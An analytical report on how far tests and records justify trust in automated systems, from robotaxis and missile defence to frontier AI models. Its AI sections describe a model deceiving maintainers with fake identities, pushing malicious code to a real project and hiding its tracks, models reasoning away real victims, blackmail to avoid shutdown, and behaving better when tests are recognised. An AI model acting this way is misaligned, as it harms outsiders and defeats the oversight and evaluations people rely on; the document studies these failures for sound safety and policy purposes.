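When developers release a model, they publish such results in a system card, which describes the model's tests. Some also write risk reports, which use the tests in a wider argument about whether their models could cause a catastrophe. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

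Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. In it, Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

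A government that relies on such a report has few ways to check it. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standardised claims that outsiders can verify or refute. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make safety tests a poor guide to how it behaves in real work, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose one model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but attacks someone in 20% of the rest. A second model never recognises a test and attacks someone in 2% of them. Both models therefore attack someone in 2% of tests. In real work, if neither suspected a test, the first would attack ten times as often as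 the second.

A model may also recognise that its surroundings are simulated without guessing that the test concerns its conduct. This can bias the result the other way, because a model that concludes that nobody real is involved may do things it would not do to a real person, just as people shoot each other in video games.

Researchers measure both kinds of awareness mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and counting the runs in which it raises the possibility. They also ask the model afterwards what the exercise was for. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, used both methods on eight recent models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but named this as a purpose of the exercise 45% of the time when asked. OpenAI's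 GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and every other model in under 10%.

The 2% figure may be too low because models don't write down everything that influences them, and the 45% figure may be too high because asking about the purpose of an exercise can suggest that it was a test.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of the traffic from its internal use. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is in one.

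### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to see the most the models could do. UK AISI did not design the exercise as an alignment test.

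On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. They found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. The model had researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some of which contained harmful files.

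The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the evaluation's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 21% should not be treated as Mythos 5's general rate of misconduct, because all the runs used the same kind of challenge. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

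UK AISI accepted some of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going outside the exercise. UK AISI also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, since it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. But Mythos 5 went outside the exercise even in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

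### What the replays changed

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it from targeting them.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers inserted into this summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. In some replays, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results, and in others they stopped it and asked about the attack.

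With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. By the rule of three, its true rate of continuing under those conditions was probably above 88%. When the researchers then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, the model still continued in three of 25 replays.

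Mythos 5 therefore responded much more to the instruction than to the facts that made the attack wrong. Ethical competence would require responding to those facts too. For example, someone demolishing a building should stop on learning that it is occupied, without being told to.

The replays began with the attack already planned, which may have made the model more likely to continue than if it had known the facts from the start. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it. Neither point explains why the model's answers changed but its conduct did not.

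Anthropic found much the same in a separate incident. During another company's test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed that run with clearer signs that the model was connected to the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved about the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

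### Saying that an attack is wrong and carrying it out

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but other models also showed a gap between their answers and their conduct. In this part of the UK AISI study, six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap.

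One reason for the gap may be that the question directs the model's attention to the possible victim, much as a benchmark item does by stating the harm. During the task itself, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The model sometimes noticed the problem and argued it away, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although it really was 2026. It also argued that the target could not be a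 stranger, because a proper exercise would never involve attacking one.

All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably motivated by finishing the task. This is suggestive, but the maintainer was real, so there were many good arguments for concluding that the maintainer was real and less need for bad ones. A fairer test would include targets that really were simulated and check whether the model ever made mistakes that stopped it from finishing.

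These results suggest that an agent's moral judgments do not reliably predict its conduct. It would be alarming if a model called the attack acceptable, but calling it wrong is only weak evidence that the model will refrain. The facsimile problem concerns whether moral reasoning produced a good answer. In these tests, even the right answer often had no effect on what the model did.

Chains of thought can also be misleading. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems in several incidents, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It also found that one of its newer monitoring programs, which reads the chain of thought, would have missed the software library attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing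 real was at stake.

### Newer models that attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Each challenge gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't try.

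| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
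| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models that scored 0%, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, deserve different amounts of trust. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5's was mostly that an attack would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore attack. OpenAI's next two models did attack more, though GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because its output nearly always described its surroundings as fake. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for more text.

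Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their outputs also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. UK AISI says it cannot confidently credit training. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate.

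Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic's own simulation, based on the software library attack, found higher rates of harmful action than UK AISI's. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's version could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, which probably made misconduct more likely. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly saying that the setting was simulated. Still, a reader who saw only the 1% figure for Opus 5 would think much better of it than one who saw only the 30% figure.

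Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real, but has now added one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of the models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low in July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher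 risk if there were one.

A reader who learns only that METR agreed could easily trust the models too much. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument for its safety gets weaker with each more capable version. Good alignment would be a more lasting reason for trust, but the review found the evidence for it inadequate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different section of the same report, makes this concern more pressing. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

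The misalignment review also had limits. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not and redacted nothing. Still, examples found in the internal version but not the public one led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

### A release that tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.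 Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so the decision probably had a commercial cost.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can affect what it sells, although a month earlier the company had released GPT-5.6 Sol despite worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that the models it does release are safe. GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier in September, stayed on sale. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, UK AISI published a finding, listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If the standard for release was only to do as well as GPT-6 Astra, it was not very high.

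Evaluation awareness also makes a failed alignment test more informative than a passed one in some respects. A pass may be misleading, because a model that recognises a test can make itself look better than it is. A failure shows that the model misbehaved even if it recognised the test, though it may have done so because it thought the situation was unreal.

### Blackmail scenarios and their critics

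Staged tests can also make people trust models too little. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model handles a fictional company's email, and the messages show that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The press reported this figure widely, often with little about the set-up.

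Anthropic built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and placed the compromising emails where the model would read them. The company said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The 96% blackmail rate therefore applies to one extreme situation and provides almost no information about how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

A month later, *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper by researchers at UK AISI, criticised research on AI "scheming". It compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some ape researchers believed that their animals were forming sentences, until a closer study of film of a chimpanzee called Nim suggested that he was often copying his teachers. According to the paper, research on scheming has similar faults, including reliance on striking anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, and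 words that assume human intentions. The paper called for better evidence of the risk, but did not argue that the risk was imaginary.

Selective publication can mislead here, as it can in a company's film. Suppose a model would misbehave in only 1% of the scenarios that researchers might invent. If they try 200, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one in which it misbehaves. Publishing only that scenario would prove that the model can misbehave, but would not distinguish it from a far more dangerous model.

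Even so, proof that something can happen is useful when a company or its customers assume that it can't. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it wrote that it was in a test (7%). This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction, although what it wrote may not show what it believed.

A later incident partly supports those who took the scenarios seriously. In a summer 2026 update on this research, Anthropic describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was coercion outside a laboratory, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it happens.

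The July incident supports the warning about deception more than the popular fear of a machine protecting itself. Mythos 5 deceived people to finish an exercise, and nobody had threatened to shut it down. UK AISI's October study met some of the demands in *Lessons from a Chimp* by varying the evidence in steps, comparing several models and recording how often each one attacked. It still used the phrase "motivated reasoning", which comes from human psychology, but it defined the phrase by observable signs and acknowledged that the motivation itself is difficult to analyse.

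## What the cases share and what evidence should warrant trust

In each of the ten cases below, people had to judge how a machine would behave from something others had shown or counted for them. Waymo's later record supports much of the trust people placed in its cars. For some other cases, hardly any record exists.

| Case | What people saw | Who chose the conditions | What many concluded | What happened in use |
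|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' moral advice | Short answers beside people's, without labels | Researchers | Chatbots have better moral judgment than people | Little evidence; in experiments, verdicts changed with the wording |
| Delphi | A score above 90% on a benchmark | Its developers | It judges most dilemmas as people do | Offensive verdicts within days, at an unknown rate |
| Tesla's 2016 film | A car driving with nobody touching the wheel | Tesla | The car could drive itself | Customers' cars still needed a supervising driver |
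| Cruise | Favourable crash statistics, then a crash video | Cruise | The cars were safe, and this one had stopped at once | The car had dragged a woman about 20 feet |
| Waymo | Crash counts and mileage | Waymo, then independent researchers | The cars crash less than people do | 68% fewer crashes, but illegal passes of school buses |
| Patriot | Explosions on television and official success rates | Combat set them; the Army kept the score | It stopped nearly every Scud | No reliable success rate for 1991; two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 |
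| Arkin's ethical governor | Simulated missions | Its designers | Robots might soon behave better than soldiers | No record; it was a prototype |
| Project Maven | Objects marked on drone video | A contractor and the military | Software could find targets | Its first users disconnected it; later, over half its detections were wrong |
| ChatGPT for people in distress | High scores on short tests | OpenAI | It responds safely in a crisis | Safeguards weakened in long conversations; the failure rate is unpublished |
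| Frontier agents | Alignment tests before release | Mostly the developers | Severe misconduct was unlikely | Mythos 5 attacked a real software project |

### Five recurring faults

Someone chooses the conditions of every test, but the choice is a fault when the conditions leave out the hard part of the job and the audience doesn't know it. Tesla's engineers had mapped the route in advance, and Arkin's simulation identified the hospital for the governor. Selected conditions can also make a machine look worse than it is, as Anthropic's blackmail scenario probably did.

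Many of the tests measured a substitute for the quality that mattered. They used readers' preferences as a measure of good advice, agreement with crowdworkers as a measure of moral judgment, and a flash in the sky as a sign that a warhead had been destroyed. Collecting more data does not fix this problem, because it only makes the measurement of the substitute more precise.

The public sometimes used a different version from the one researchers had tested, as with NEDA's chatbot Tessa. Waymo's totals have a milder form of this problem because they combine many versions of its software.

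Counts of good or bad events also mean little unless we know how much the system was used. Patriot's two attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 look rare compared with the number of coalition flights but common compared with the number of engagements, so two people who each saw only one comparison might draw opposite conclusions. People shared Delphi's worst answers without the total number of answers it had given, which probably made others trust it less than a random sample would have.

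The fifth fault is that the party that wanted trust usually controlled the evidence. This can do damage even when nobody is dishonest. Patriot units kept so few radar recordings in 1991 that outsiders knew about as little as they would have if the Army had hidden the data.

Waymo's evidence has fewer of these faults than the rest. It covers ordinary use and includes the mileage, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But crash data was a poor measure of whether the cars drove lawfully around school buses.

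### Differences between the cases

A car crash is obvious within seconds, and the police, insurers and injured people all have reasons to record it. A person who takes a chatbot's bad advice about a colleague may never find out that it was bad. A mistaken airstrike is obvious to the people it hits, but investigators may not reach the site for years, and the army that carried it out holds the targeting data.

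Some harms are also easier to count than others. People can usually agree on whether a car has hit someone, but clinicians often disagreed about whether ChatGPT had replied well to a person in crisis. There may be no agreed definition of failure for moral advice.

The people harmed by a machine's error are often not the people who decided to rely on it. A robotaxi passenger can look up the company's crash rate and take a bus instead, but a pedestrian or a family living near a military target has no such choice. Outside checks matter more in these cases because the people who approve a system lose less from its mistakes when strangers are harmed.

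Companies and armies often have good reasons for secrecy. Conversations about suicide are private, and a published list of targets would help the enemy. But they can still show this information to a regulator with the right clearance or privacy rules.

These differences affect how much each kind of evidence can contribute. A record of use can provide most of the evidence needed to trust cars, because crashes are visible and fairly frequent, but it can provide much less for a frontier model whose worst failure might happen only once.

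### What to require, and in what order

The developer should begin with a precise claim about a stated use. "Our cars are safe" is too vague to refute. "On surface streets in Phoenix, our cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver" specifies a place, an outcome and a comparison, so someone could show that it was false.

Outsiders should then choose scenarios the developer has not seen. In the first section's invented example, passing twenty such independent scenarios was far stronger evidence than the company's best film. Testers should vary whatever might matter, such as light, weather and the number of people in danger. They will still miss things, such as the private code one of Ash's users had for self-harm.

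No set of scenarios covers everything, so testers also need evidence about the reasons behind good behaviour. They can get some from adversarial tests, which can change details that should not matter, and from confirmatory tests, which change details that should matter. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident were in effect a confirmatory test, and the model's failure gave good reason to distrust it in untested situations.

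Test results apply only to the version tested, so the developer has to prove that people are using that version. For a program in a car, an inspector can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. A chatbot is harder to check, because its behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters and tools. The developer and the regulator should agree in advance which changes require a new test.

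After that, the developer can release the system gradually and count how often it faces the situations that matter for the claim. For school buses, these are encounters with stopped buses, and for chatbots, they are conversations with people at risk. The developer should expand the release only when the record at one stage meets a standard set beforehand.

Incident reports should be mandatory, with clear definitions, deadlines and a duty to correct omissions. They also need denominators, such as miles driven, which American rules on robotaxi crashes do not require. Clear definitions would also save work. Teoh and colleagues judged each crash description by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA needs periodic approval to collect even the existing reports, and it has asked for comments on reinstating that approval, with changes, after an earlier three-year approval (NHTSA,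 2026).

A company can leave the worst part of an incident out of its reports, as Cruise did. Independent assessors therefore need access to logs and staff, and the right to publish what they find.

Finally, before the release, a regulator should set the conditions for withdrawing permission. Once a service has customers and revenue, a company can find reasons to continue that would have seemed weak beforehand. For example, a regulator might have ruled in advance that if Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus after the company declared the fault fixed, they could not operate in school-run hours until an outside test confirmed the fix.

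### The list applied to ChatGPT in a suicidal crisis

ChatGPT is a useful test case because more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with it, and no regulator had to approve it for this use.

| Requirement | What would meet it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with suicidal users contain a dangerous reply" | Percentage improvements with no starting rate |
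| Unseen scenarios | Outside clinicians write long conversations and keep them secret | Outside tests, many of them short or already published |
| Reasons | The danger changes while the wording hardly does, and the reverse | OpenAI's own tests in which no single message reveals the danger |
| Same version | New tests after any change to the model, instructions or filters | System cards for new models; none of the tests before the April 2025 update measured sycophancy |
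| Gradual release | Clinicians read a random sample of risky conversations at each stage | Trials with real users, of unpublished size |
| Incident reports | Dangerous replies, and the number of risky conversations | From July 2027, California will require counts of referrals, but not of people who needed one |
| Independent access | Approved researchers sample conversations under privacy rules | No comparable arrangement |
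| Withdrawal | The old version returns if the rate of dangerous replies passes a set limit | OpenAI decides case by case |

Testing the claim in the first row would take fairly little work. By the rule of three, it would require about 3,000 risky conversations with no dangerous reply, or about one for every 400 people who show ChatGPT such signs in a week. At ten minutes each, clinicians could read them in 500 hours, about a week's work for 13 people. Long conversations would take more time, and a detector would also flag some that involved no risk, but the workload does not explain why outsiders have no such figure.

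So far, the evidence supports relying on ChatGPT to suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but not to keep someone safe through hundreds of messages.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Engineers already have a way to combine evidence of this kind, called a safety case. They start with a claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe on these streets in daylight". They divide it into smaller claims, for instance that the car detects pedestrians, that it stays still when it can't tell what it has hit, and that its remote staff give correct answers. Under each claim they set out the evidence and the assumptions.

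This structure lets a critic challenge a specific claim. It also shows how quickly small doubts add up. If an argument needs five independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the argument has a 77% chance of holding.

Outside reviewers found a weak link of this sort in one of Anthropic's risk reports. In February 2026 the company argued that its models posed very little risk from automated research, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be useful, so the judgment depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The conclusion may still have been right, but the review let readers see how little evidence supported that part of it.

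A safety case can also become paperwork that justifies a decision already made. An RAF Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

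UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The 2026 paper *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* explains that older car standards, which cover faulty parts and functional shortcomings, are insufficient for highly automated driving. UL 4600 gives developers long lists of points to consider but states that they are incomplete. In a passage that GlobalSpec reproduces, the standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

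UL 4600 is still in its third edition, which added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). It does not require a company to hire an outside assessor (*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*), so a developer can follow it and still control most of the evidence.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

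The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the British government that outside role. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its makers designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The transport secretary must judge this with the help of a statement of safety principles, and must report every year on how the whole fleet performs. The Act also provides for independent investigations and for sanctions.

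The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, contains ten draft principles, including obeying traffic law, adapting to the weather, responding to emergency services and taking particular care with vulnerable road users. The draft uses the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver.

Under the government's draft, a vehicle is judged by whether it behaves as a careful and competent driver would. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, because it expects early British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results and because collision figures arrive too late to help with a first authorisation.

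That is a sensible place to start, but the government goes further and considers that vehicles showing these behaviours "collectively will be equivalent" to careful and competent drivers. Whether this holds in real use depends on how closely the tests resemble it. A car can behave carefully in every scenario an examiner tries and still drive past a stopped school bus, so much of the evidence will have to come from the annual report.

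Under the tenth principle, comparisons with human drivers must come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so Waymo's American figures would not be enough by themselves. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee says it remains unconvinced that American safety results will carry over to London's complicated streets.

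Most of the Act is not yet in force. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects it to be fully in force from late 2027. The government brought forward the part on permits for driverless passenger services, which took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. Applicants must provide plans for safety and for handling incidents, as Mondaq reports, and services in London also need Transport for London's consent.

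Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver, and that nobody had yet used the new permits. The service will provide experience of London's streets, but its record will reflect the driver's corrections as well as the software's driving, as Tesla's does.

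### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They combine several kinds of evidence, so that each can cover gaps in the others:

- Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the system's life.
- Simulations cover situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, and the manufacturer must show that the simulator is credible.
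- Track tests show how a real vehicle responds to staged hazards.
- Road tests show how it copes with ordinary traffic.
- Monitoring after release counts what the vehicles do in use, with the help of data recorders on board.

The manufacturer uses this evidence in a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

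The rules contain few fixed tests with a pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. Manufacturers therefore can't prepare for a known set of scenarios the way Delphi's developers could train for a known kind of question. But much depends on the skill of the officials who read the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver and doesn't treat any single approach as best, so two companies could meet the same standard using quite different comparisons.

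The forum put the rules into two legal instruments. Countries that apply the first, UN Regulation 185, recognise one another's approvals, so a careless authority in one country could let a poor system into others. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of this regulation on 30 July. It will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object. The second is a global technical regulation with similar content, for countries such as the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must decide how much of it to put into national law. A working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to both, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

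In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as proof that the technology works. "The true test of these systems will come from operational experience," it said.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Frontier AI models have no comparable approval system. Outside groups have tested them for years, but often on the developers' terms. METR (2026), for example, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text it published.

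Such tests also came late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses much of the risk. A company may use a model internally long before the public sees it. The risk also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to bad behaviour, which outsiders can't learn by questioning the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, therefore wants assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

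Two companies began versions of this in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the arrangement as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control during training,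 testing and internal use. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limits it worked under.

That right matters a great deal because it lets readers distinguish "we found nothing" from "we could not look". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary action, but concludes that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge.

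Other critics doubt that employee-like access is enough to make an assessor independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority seems more serious, because the government bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares its assessors have legal authority, while METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

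Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such assessments. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in a favourable result. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what assessors should see or how they should report it.

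These arrangements give outsiders more independent access than they had before, though the companies can still end them. Nobody can judge the OpenAI pilots until the assessors publish.

### A record requires deployment first

A system can build a record only if people use it, so demanding a record before allowing any use would block every new system. A gradual release mostly avoids this problem, because the first stage needs only enough evidence to justify a small risk.

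The British government is right that a small pilot can't show very much. At the rates Waymo calculates for human drivers in its American cities, people driving two million miles would have about 0.4 crashes with serious injuries, so a pilot of that length with none would be almost no evidence of safety. But human drivers would have between seven and eight crashes with any injury, and a fleet as dangerous as they are would have two or fewer only about 2% of the time. Regulators could also count more frequent events, such as traffic offences and interventions by remote staff.

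The objection has more force for frontier models, because nobody should wait for a record of catastrophes before deciding whether to trust them. The case for trusting them has to rest instead on tests, inspection of the company's safeguards, and limits on what the model can access.

### Delay costs lives

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made this objection in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared American road deaths under different policies in hundreds of possible futures. One policy allowed self-driving cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average driver, and the others allowed them only once they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting almost never saved lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The British government gives a similar reason for not setting a standard above "careful and competent".

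Their argument against waiting for near perfection is convincing, but it assumes that a regulator knows when a car has become 10% safer. No company could supply that evidence before a release. At Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers have injury crashes, a 10% improvement would stand out from chance only after about 90 million miles, or about 16 billion for fatal crashes alone.

Large differences show up much sooner. Over five million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes, a car half as dangerous would have about nine, and a car twice as dangerous would have about 38. Waymo's fleet has recently driven that far in roughly nine days, and a fleet a tenth the size would need about three months. If the car is safer than human drivers, a three-month delay would also lead to deaths, but far fewer than the long delays Kalra and Groves studied. Such a short trial could still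 miss rare faults, so incident reporting has to continue afterwards.

The comparison also assumes that the technology saves the same kind of people it endangers. This is roughly true for road users, but not for a family that targeting software misidentifies as fighters.

### Human drivers need only a short test

A British learner drives with an examiner for about 40 minutes and may then drive alone for decades, so it can seem unfair to require a machine to drive millions of miles first.

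Regulators do borrow from the human driving test to assess automated vehicles. Britain's driving examiners and its vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework used to assess learner drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a higher standard, which would compare automated vehicles with drivers good enough to start training as examiners.

But the 40 minutes are only part of the evidence about a learner. Millions of people have passed similar tests, and their later crash records show roughly what a pass predicts. The examiner can also assume a great deal. Someone who stops for a pedestrian at noon will almost certainly recognise one at dusk, and will know without being taught that nobody should drive on with a person under the car. Cruise's software could handle traffic for hours and still lack that response.

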